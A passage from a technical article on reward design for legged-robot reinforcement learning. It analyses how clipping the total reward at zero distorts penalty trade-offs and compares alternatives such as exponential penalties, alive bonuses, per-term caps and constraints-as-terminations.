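Under the plain sum, free fall loses far more reward than the other two descents. With the clip, it loses no more than the gentlest descent and less than the one at 0.5 m/s, because it is short and the clip limits the loss to 1.5 per second, which it reaches for most of the fall. The landing adds penalties for torque and joint acceleration, but with the clip these can reduce the reward by at most 0.03 per time step. A real policy would also have to account for the risk of falling over, which could easily outweigh a difference of this size.

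### Variance

The function max(0, X) is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, which makes it convex. The average output of a convex function is at least as large as its output at the average input. Clipping can therefore give a gamble a higher average score than a guaranteed reward equal to the gamble's original average, or even than a larger guaranteed reward.

For example, a careful gait might have a net reward of 1 at every step, while a hasty gait has 1.5 on 70 percent of its steps and −10 on the rest. The hasty gait averages −1.95 under the plain sum but 1.05 with the clip, which puts it ahead of the careful gait. Replacing −10 with −1,000 would not change the clipped average. Since the net reward can't exceed 1.5, the hasty gait needs good steps more than two-thirds of the time to come out ahead, but its other steps can be arbitrarily bad.

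For a normally distributed net reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected clipped reward is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), as derived earlier. Its slope with respect to μ is Φ(μ/σ). Differentiating with respect to σ instead gives

μ × φ(μ/σ) × (−μ/σ²) + φ(μ/σ) + (μ²/σ²) × φ(μ/σ) = φ(μ/σ).

Dividing the second slope by the first shows how much average reward a policy can give up for each unit of extra spread and still break even, for small changes:

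| Mean net reward, μ | Average reward worth giving up per unit of spread |
| --- | --- |
| −σ | 1.53 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| σ | 0.29 |
| 2σ | 0.06 |
| 3σ | 0.004 |

The clip creates a strong incentive for erratic motion when the mean net reward is near zero, but almost none once the mean is three standard deviations above zero. Assuming a normal distribution overstates the effect for a robot that already tracks well, because its net reward has little room to rise. Variation matters only if the net reward sometimes falls below zero. For example, a gait whose reward alternates between 0.5 and 1.5 has the same average with or without the clip.

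### Reward changes that keep the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function are sure to leave the best policy unchanged. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. Another is to add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′. In this formula, Φ is not the normal probability used above but a "potential", a function that assigns a number to each state. Over an endless episode with a bounded potential, the added rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states, this holds for every possible sequence of states and actions, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

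Reward changes that don't have the potential form may make a worse policy optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under the theorem, this form is necessary only if nothing further is known about the task or its rewards. For example, clipping doesn't have this form, but it is harmless if no policy can ever reach a negative total reward.

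According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), potential-based rewards must sum to zero around any closed loop of states in the undiscounted case. A walking robot returns to nearly the same posture with every stride. If each stride includes a footfall with a negative total reward, clipping adds the amount needed to bring that total up to zero. These additions are never negative, so they can't cancel out over a loop as potential-based rewards do.

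*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves more generally that adding a reward F preserves the ranking of policies for every possible original reward only if all policies do equally well under F alone. Shortfalls fail this condition because a policy that stumbles more collects more of them. But the theorem keeps F fixed while the original reward varies, and the shortfall is computed from the original reward, so the theorem doesn't prove that the clip changes the best policy for a particular robot. That depends on whether any rival policy satisfies the inequality given earlier.

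The clip can also spoil a potential-based reward that an engineer adds inside the sum. Say a robot has a net reward of 0.2 at every step, and the engineer adds a potential that increases with body height. If the robot drops its body in one step, it loses 1, and if it rises again over the next four steps, it gains 0.25 on each. The plain sum over the five steps is

(0.2 − 1) + 4 × (0.2 + 0.25) = 1.0,

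the same as for a robot that keeps its height. With the clip, the first step counts as zero and the total is 1.8, so the robot earns an extra 0.8 every time it drops and rises.

This kind of loop appears in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains language models on multi-turn tasks. Its reward limits any single loss to 0.3. An agent that undoes the first condition in a chain of three, restores it and checks the chain again gains 0.3, although the task is back where it started, so the paper doesn't claim that its clipped reward preserves the best policy. The limit applied on only 0.4 to 5.2 percent of turns. A version that kept both positive and negative credit avoided two training collapses, which the paper gives as a reason to keep both signs.

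### Several objectives, one score

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning treats the reward as a list of numbers, one for each objective. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) examines which changes to such a list are safe. Adding a potential-based term to any objective shifts that objective's total by the same amount for all policies, so it doesn't favor one trade-off over another.

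Training a single policy with PPO requires combining the list of reward terms into one score, which is called scalarisation. The weighted sum is linear, and clipping it at zero makes the scalarisation nonlinear.

Under a weighted sum with positive weights, if two policies have the same task total, the one with the lower penalty total always scores higher. Clipping can reverse this order. In the example with two steps, both plans have a task total of 2, but the burst scores higher even though its penalty total is 3.2, compared with 1.6 for steady effort.

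Nonlinear scores are useful in this field because some of them can lead to good compromises that no weighted sum would select. Clipping at zero offers little of that benefit. Among policies whose net reward X is the same at every step, max(0, X) gives the same ranking as X, apart from ties at zero, so it misses any compromise that the weighted sum misses. Beyond those ties, the rankings differ only when the net reward varies between steps and is sometimes negative. In that case, clipping favours policies with larger shortfalls below zero.

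### What happened in Atari games

No direct comparison on walking robots is known, so the closest observed cases are Atari programs that limited each reward to between −1 and 1. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used a similar clip and warned that losing the differences in reward size could hurt performance.

The warning proved correct in Ms. Pac-Man. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that a program trained with the clip gave ghosts no more priority than pellets, although a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points. Without the clip, their program hunted ghosts and scored higher. The clip had removed the differences in size between rewards, which is the same kind of loss as removing differences in severity between penalties.

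In Time Pilot, by contrast, the program scored more with the clip. Without it, the program learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. With the clip, it ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which gave little weight in both programs to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. A more faithful reward can still lead to a worse result if later rewards get too little weight.

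The version without the clip did at least as well in 32 of 57 games. Its median score advantage was only 0.4 percent, but the mean was 34 percent, and scores in some games rose or fell drastically. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that clipping makes the program maximise how often it gets a reward instead of how much it gets. According to *Return-based Scaling*, this happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

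Once a step's total reward is negative, clipping it at zero makes the size of the penalty irrelevant. Only the number of such steps and the task reward lost on each still matter. This is probably a poor fit for legged robots, because one hard landing can break a part that would survive thousands of mild ones. It would suit a machine that every rough step damaged about equally.

### Where the losses matter on a robot

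For a trained policy, there is a simple limit on how much the clip can have cost. Let B be the best policy under the clipped objective. No other policy A has a higher clipped return, so L(A) + S(A) ≤ L(B) + S(B), and therefore

L(A) − L(B) ≤ S(B) − S(A) ≤ S(B).

Under the plain sum, no policy can beat B by more than the total of B's shortfalls. An engineer can estimate these by subtracting the sum of the logged terms from the total reward. If 1 percent of the steps in a 20-second episode (10 steps) have negative totals, with an average shortfall of 2, the shortfalls add up to 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.4. A robot that walks fairly well earns about 22.6 per episode, so training with the clip has lost it less than 2 percent of its return. If B's total is never negative, B is also the best policy under the plain sum.

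The limit assumes that training found the best policy, which nobody can check for a neural network. It also doesn't hold in reverse, because a policy can be best under the plain sum and never have a negative total, yet still score lower than another policy once the program clips the total, as steady effort did in the two-step example.

An average over all terrain can also hide low totals on stairs. Rudin and colleagues tested their policy with a forward command of 0.75 m/s on stairs that were 30 cm deep and up to 20 cm high. At that speed, a body that follows the slope of the highest stairs moves up or down at 0.5 m/s. The penalty for this motion alone is 1.0, while the maximum reward for tracking is 1.5. If the body's vertical speed also varies smoothly by 0.2 m/s to either side, the total is negative about 31 percent of the time, even with perfect tracking and no other penalties. The policy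 managed such stairs nearly every time, so totals this low evidently don't rule out success. But when they are clipped, the robot gets little or no reward for placing a foot softly on the terrain where hard impacts are most likely.

Clipping is also likely while a robot recovers from a push. Every ten seconds during training, the 2021 program pushes each robot, changing its velocity by up to 1 m/s along each horizontal axis. A push of 1 m/s straight ahead cuts the reward for linear velocity from 1 to 0.02. Even with a perfect turning rate, the task reward falls to 0.52, and the penalty for a vertical speed of 0.36 m/s is enough to cancel it.

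The robot might recover gently in 0.5 seconds at a net reward of −0.5 per second, or forcefully in 0.4 seconds at −1.5 per second, and then earn 1.13 per second for walking. Over the half second, the unclipped reward totals −0.25 for the gentle recovery and −0.49 for the forceful one. With clipping, the totals are 0 and 0.11, so the forceful recovery scores higher. An engineer may well accept that, since a fall can do more damage than a moment of high torque. But the torque weight no longer determines how much force the robot should use to recover a tenth of a second sooner.

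## Other ways to keep penalties from overwhelming the task

An engineer who wants the torque penalty to apply in full during a stumble can drop the clip and protect the task in another way. In the earlier effort example, dropping the clip changes which behavior earns more reward. With a task reward of 1 on each of two steps, the plain sum is higher for steady effort (penalties of 0.8 and 0.8), while the clipped total is higher for a single burst (3.2 and 0).

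### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained a small quadruped called Mini Cheetah to run at up to 3.75 m/s. They add up the positive terms and the penalties separately and combine them as

r = T × exp(−cP),

with c = 0.2. Each unit of penalty then cuts the reward by 18 percent. The stated reasons are that the reward is always positive and that this discourages the policy from ending an episode early. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, use the same form with c = 0.02 for a policy whose gait an operator can adjust. They were concerned that a robot might abandon its task or end the episode when penalties overwhelm the task reward. With a product, progress on the task always increases the reward, and it does so more when the motion is gentle.

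The slopes of this function show what it preserves. If penalty i has weight wᵢ, then

change in r per unit of task reward = exp(−cP)
change in r per unit of term i = −c × wᵢ × T × exp(−cP).

Dividing the second expression for one penalty by the same expression for another gives wᵢ/wⱼ. Within a step, the weights therefore set the trade-off between penalties, however large their total is. Both slopes shrink as P grows, but neither reaches zero while T is positive.

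This helps an untrained policy. With the clip, the lurching robot described earlier gains nothing by speeding up from 0.5 to 0.75 m/s. With the exponential form and c = 0.2, the same change raises its reward from 0.55 to 0.87. Even at 0.5 m/s, lurching scores slightly higher than standing still, which earns 0.52, so the robot has an incentive to start moving.

The exponential form still limits how much a penalty can reduce the reward. The reduction on a step is T × (1 − exp(−cP)), which is always less than that step's task reward, T. This holds for any weight, so a large weight is no better at ruling out a motion than it is with the clip. Penalties also have little effect on a robot that is no longer moving at its commanded velocity, because its task reward is already small. The falling robot's task reward is 0.03, so even a perfectly gentle fall would gain it less than 0.03.

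The value of c decides whether steady effort or the burst scores higher:

| c | Steady effort | Burst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| 0.02 | 1.97 | 1.94 |

To find where the order changes, let x = exp(−0.8c). Steady effort earns 2x, and the burst earns 1 + x⁴, because its penalty of 3.2 is four times 0.8. The two are equal when

x⁴ − 2x + 1 = (x − 1)(x³ + x² + x − 1) = 0.

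The only positive solutions are x = 1, which means no penalty, and x ≈ 0.544, which gives c ≈ 0.76. For a single squared penalty, the reward curves downward as effort grows until P reaches 1/(2c), then curves upward. Small variations in effort therefore lower the average reward only while P is below that threshold, which is 2.5 for c = 0.2.

However, a small c also weakens the penalties. For small penalties, T × exp(−cP) is roughly T − cTP, so one unit of penalty lowers the reward by only cT. At T = 1 and c = 0.2, that is about a fifth of the reduction in the plain sum. Clipping with all penalty weights cut to a fifth would also reward steady effort more than the burst, at 1.68 against 1.36. At c = 1, where small penalties lower the reward as much as in the plain sum, the exponential form rewards the burst more, as the clip does, but by 0.14 instead of 0.60. Its main advantage over the clip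 is therefore that the reward never goes flat.

Rough motions also still reduce the total reward less when they happen on the same step. In the earlier example, putting the hard landing and the burst of torque on the same step earned an extra 1.0 with the clip, compared with an extra 0.07 with the exponential form and c = 0.2.

An engineer can't copy c from one program to another, because its effect depends on the scale of the penalties. In Ji and colleagues' reward, a torque of 10 newton-metres at each of twelve joints cuts the reward by 13 percent, and 15 newton-metres cuts it by 28 percent. In Margolis and Agrawal's table, a thigh or calf collision has a weight of 0.02. With c = 0.02, one collision would cut the reward by only 0.04 percent, making the penalty almost pointless. Dividing the penalty by 0.02 instead of multiplying would cut the reward by 63 percent, so the printed formula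 may not match the program. Because LeggedGym-Ex multiplies its weights by the time step of 0.02 seconds, replacing its clip with an exponential would require a c 50 times as large for the same effect.

Multiplying penalty factors together doesn't always keep the ratios between penalties fixed. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* multiplies a factor for power by a factor for torque, each falling linearly from 1 at zero to 0 at the robot's maximum. If power is at a fraction x of its maximum and torque at a fraction y, the product is (1 − x)(1 − y). A small increase in x then lowers the product (1 − y)/(1 − x) times as much as an equal increase in y, and this ratio changes with both x and y. The exponential form keeps the ratio fixed because it depends on the penalties only through their weighted sum.

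### A constant reward for every step

An alive bonus adds a constant b to the reward on every step until the episode ends. Over an episode of N steps, the bonus adds

b × (1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = b × (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. This amount is the same for any two episodes of equal length, so the bonus can't change their order, and every trade-off in the plain sum survives.

The worst step in the effort example has a net reward of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, so b must be at least 2.2 to make every step non-negative. With b = 2.2, steady effort earns 4.8 and the burst earns 3.2. The difference is 1.6, the same as in the plain sum.

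The bonus changes the comparison between episodes of different lengths. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that, after multiplying the return by 1 − γ, adding a constant to the reward adds exactly that constant times a survival probability. This is the probability that the episode is still running at a random time, chosen with probability proportional to the discount at that time.

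A bonus large enough to cover a bad fall makes survival very valuable. In the earlier comparison at a command of 0.5 m/s, walking had a higher return than standing still if the robot fell less often than about once every six seconds. A bonus of 2.2 raises that interval to about 21 seconds, while clipping leaves it unchanged.

Since most penalties have no upper limit, no finite bonus keeps every step non-negative. In practice it doesn't have to, because falling is unattractive whenever the expected return from continuing is positive. Ending episodes early also limits how bad a step can get. *HuMBLE*, a 2026 project on humanoid walking, combines a constant survival reward with early termination for large contact forces, self-collisions and large deviations from the intended posture. Its imitation reward needs both. Each tracking term has the form

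5 × exp(−e/10) − e²,

where e is the error divided by the typical variation in the recorded motion. The term turns negative once e exceeds about 2, and it has no lower limit.

The right size for the survival bonus depends on the other reward terms. For a comparison policy trained without human motion data, *HuMBLE* used many more penalties and adjusted the survival bonus to suit them. An engineer who raises a penalty weight may also have to raise the bonus, and a larger bonus makes the robot more cautious.

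### Limits on single terms

If an engineer caps each penalty separately, the reward becomes

r = T − min(P₁, m₁) − min(P₂, m₂) − …,

where mᵢ is the cap on penalty i. Any two penalties below their caps trade at the ratio of their weights, whatever the other terms are doing. At a vertical speed of 0.7 m/s, for example, the clip on the total made extra torque free. With separate caps, raising the torque from 10 to 80 newton-metres per joint costs the full 1.51 again, unless torque reaches a cap of its own.

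A penalty stops growing once it reaches its cap. In the effort example, a cap of 1 would give the burst a total of 1.0, the same as clipping the total. Steady effort scores higher than the burst only if the cap is above 1.6. A capped penalty can rule out a motion only if the cap exceeds all the reward the motion might gain.

Capping each penalty separately can still leave the total reward negative, so the incentive to fall can return. But the total can't go below zero by more than the sum of the caps. Adding an alive bonus equal to that sum therefore makes every reward non-negative, which a bonus without caps could not guarantee.

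Some designs combine a cap and a bonus in one formula. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, train a simulated quadruped with an arm to move and reach under lunar gravity. They replace the penalty on power with a reward for using little of it:

w × exp(−power/μ) = w − w × (1 − exp(−power/μ)),

where w is the weight and μ sets how fast the reward falls. The right-hand side is an alive bonus of w minus a penalty that can never exceed w. They treat abrupt actions in the same way. Each such term has a smooth cap, but the ratio between two of them changes with their sizes, because a term loses most of its slope once it is far above its μ. A robot that stands still also collects nearly the full reward for gentleness.

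A reward term can also get steeper near a limit. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2024) uses a relaxed logarithmic barrier to guide gait, foot clearance and body height. An ordinary logarithmic barrier grows without bound as a quantity approaches its limit. The relaxed version stays finite, so a robot that crosses the limit still gets a usable signal for returning.

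### Moving a penalty outside the clip

Another option is to keep the clip but subtract a few chosen penalties after it:

r = max(0, T − P_in) − P_out.

In LeggedGym-Ex, this means leaving the chosen term out of the loop that adds up the rewards and subtracting it after the line that clips the total, as the program already does for the termination penalty.

The penalties in P_out keep their full weight and their ratios to each other at every step, so an engineer can use them to rule out a motion. If knocking a shin against a stair brings 2 units of later reward, a collision weight above 2 makes the knock lower the total reward again. Penalties inside the clip still share one limit, the task reward. When their sum exceeds it, the robot gains nothing by reducing them, but it still gains by reducing a penalty in P_out.

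Leaving a penalty outside the clip can reward the wrong behaviour if the penalty applies all the time. With torque outside the clip, a robot in the zero region gains nothing by tracking better, but it gains by going limp. It can also gain by falling. A robot that stays in the zero region forever and uses 30 newton-metres at each joint has a return of −0.43, so falling immediately is better even with a termination penalty of 0.2. At 10 newton-metres, the return is −0.05, and the same termination penalty is enough to make falling worse. Collision and joint-limit penalties are better suited to being left outside the clip than torque penalties, because a robot can usually stay up without colliding or exceeding its joint limits.

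### Making violations cut off future reward

Chane-Sane and colleagues replace most penalties with limits. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, gives each limited quantity an excess vᵢ, the amount by which it is above its limit, or zero if it is within the limit. The probability that a step ends all reward from then on is

δ = the largest value of pᵢ × min(1, vᵢ/Mᵢ) over all limits.

Here pᵢ is the highest probability that limit i can cause, and Mᵢ is a running average of the largest excess in recent batches of training data. Suppose a joint applies 3.5 newton-metres against a limit of 3, the largest recent excess is 1, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The program doesn't draw a random number or reset the robot. It multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and also reduces the weight on everything afterwards, so the reward at step t counts with a weight of

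γᵗ × (1 − δ₀) × (1 − δ₁) × … × (1 − δₜ).

After five steps at δ = 0.125, about half of the later reward remains, and after ten steps, about a quarter. A violation can therefore remove far more reward than it can under the clip, where the most it can remove is one step's task reward.

The change takes a few lines in an existing PPO program. Many earlier constraint methods need extra terms in the policy's loss function and extra critics to predict future violations. Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method with one of these in simulation on flat ground. Averaged over four training runs, their policy earned a total tracking reward of 683, compared with 593 for the other method, and exceeded the torque limit far less often.

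With every pᵢ set to 1, the robot learned nothing and its reward was zero. The paper suggests that overly strict limits prevent exploration. Clipping the total reward at zero carries the same danger when penalties are very large at the start of training.

The policies also worked on a real Solo-12. Across stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body, the version with a tracking reward succeeded on 79 percent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. Another version, which made velocity tracking a limit instead of a reward, succeeded on 91 percent of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 percent of the time. Most of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, which the version with a tracking reward often did not attempt.

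The method does not score gentler motion higher as long as the motion stays within its limits. If the effort example had a limit of 1.5 per step and no other penalty, the burst would score lower than steady effort for any δ above zero, but efforts of 1.4 and 0.6 would score the same as 1 and 1. An engineer who wants gentle motion still needs a penalty or reward that encourages it.

### Why the reward must not be negative

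Cutting off future reward encourages violations when that reward is negative. For the robot with its foot wedged under a stair, a violation with δ = 0.25 would raise the unclipped return from −4.2 to −3.15, so the robot would gain by breaking a limit on purpose, just as it can gain by falling when future reward is negative.

Chane-Sane and colleagues note that any reward with a lower bound would work, since adding a constant can make it non-negative. But that constant is an alive bonus, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons* shows that it strengthens the incentive to survive. The choice of constant therefore affects how strictly the policy respects its limits.

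Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that ordinary penalties undermine the method for a reason separate from the sign of the total. Multiplying the whole reward by 1 − δ shrinks the penalties too, so a robot that exceeds a torque limit is penalised less for the power it uses at that moment. They therefore reward low power instead of penalising high power. The argument is only partly convincing. When δ reaches 1, the reward on that step is zero in either form, so power use doesn't affect it. And if the total and all later rewards are positive, a violation lowers the return with or without penalties. Their design guarantees a non-negative total, but clipping the total at zero would too.

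*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total reward doesn't always have to stay at or above zero in practice. It subtracts a power penalty from the tracking reward without clipping the result, so the total can be negative. The penalty rises from zero over the first 12,000 updates, which keeps the reward positive early on, when violations are most common. The trained policy exceeded each of its limits on at most 0.5 percent of steps.

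### Penalties and limits compared directly

Kordos and colleagues also tested whether ordinary penalties could replace the limits. They trained all the policies below on rough ground with a simulated Go2. They measured cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, on flat ground. The violation rate is for the limit and joint with the most violations.

| Treatment of the limits | Steps in violation | Cost of transport |
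| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations cut off future reward | 0.5% | 0.28 |
| Penalty proportional to the excess | 1.9% | 0.34 |
| Reward terms from Rudin and colleagues | 13.3% | 0.64 |
| No limits, only a power penalty | 53.4% | 1.53 |

All four policies had an elevation map of the ground. The policy trained with the proportional penalty exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often as the one trained with the limits that cut off future reward, and its largest excess was about 14 times as big.

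The comparison favours limits, but it doesn't prove that penalties can't match them. Kordos and colleagues used a single penalty weight for limits in different units and tried only three values. Only one value produced a stable trot, and they trained three policies with it, compared with twelve for each of the other methods. Separate weights might have done better. But the limit-based method is meant to avoid tuning a weight for every limit, since an engineer can write a torque limit directly in newton-metres.

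*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) combines the method with learned motion styles, and *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses it for catching tumbling objects. According to the second paper, taking the largest δ instead of the sum lets an engineer add limits without retuning the existing ones. But it also reduces the penalty for simultaneous violations. Two violations with δ = 0.2 leave 80 percent of the later reward if they happen on the same step and 64 percent if they happen on different steps.

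Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues warn that setting pᵢ below 1 strongly discourages the robot from breaking a limit but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The best policy will still break the limit when the gain is worth more than the expected loss. They set pᵢ to 1 for limits that must never be broken, such as those on body contacts and peak foot forces. They reported no violations of these in simulation, and the robot spent as little as a tenth as much time beyond its other limits as one trained without any limits.

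Even pᵢ = 1 doesn't quite make a limit absolute, because the formula divides each excess by the largest recent one. If the foot-force limit is 50 newtons and the largest recent excess is 100, a force of 60 newtons gives δ = 0.1. The same force gives a larger δ as the large violations disappear from training.

These limits also apply to each moment separately. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* proves that, in general, its survival measure can stay the same while the total amount of violation grows without bound. The method therefore suits a torque limit better than a budget, such as the energy in a battery. It also has no mechanism to stop a trained robot from taking a forbidden action, so engineers who need one would have to add a separate safety system that can override the policy.

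### How the methods compare

The last column of the table concerns whether an engineer can make a motion unprofitable even if it brings a large later gain.

| Method | No gain from falling | Severity counted | Ratios between penalties kept | Prohibition possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | no | yes | yes | yes, with a large enough weight |
| Total clipped at zero | yes | until the penalty reaches T | until the penalty reaches T | no |
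| Exponential form | yes, if T is never negative | yes, but the loss stays below T | yes, within a step | no |
| Alive bonus | yes, if the bonus is large enough | yes | yes | yes, but the bonus may have to grow too |
| Caps on single penalties | only with a bonus that covers the caps | up to each cap | below the caps | only if the cap exceeds the gain |
| Chosen penalties outside the clip | only if they stay small or a fall costs more | fully for those outside | always among those outside | yes, for those outside |
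| Violations cut off future reward | yes, if rewards are never negative | above the limit, relative to recent violations | no | nearly, with pᵢ = 1 |
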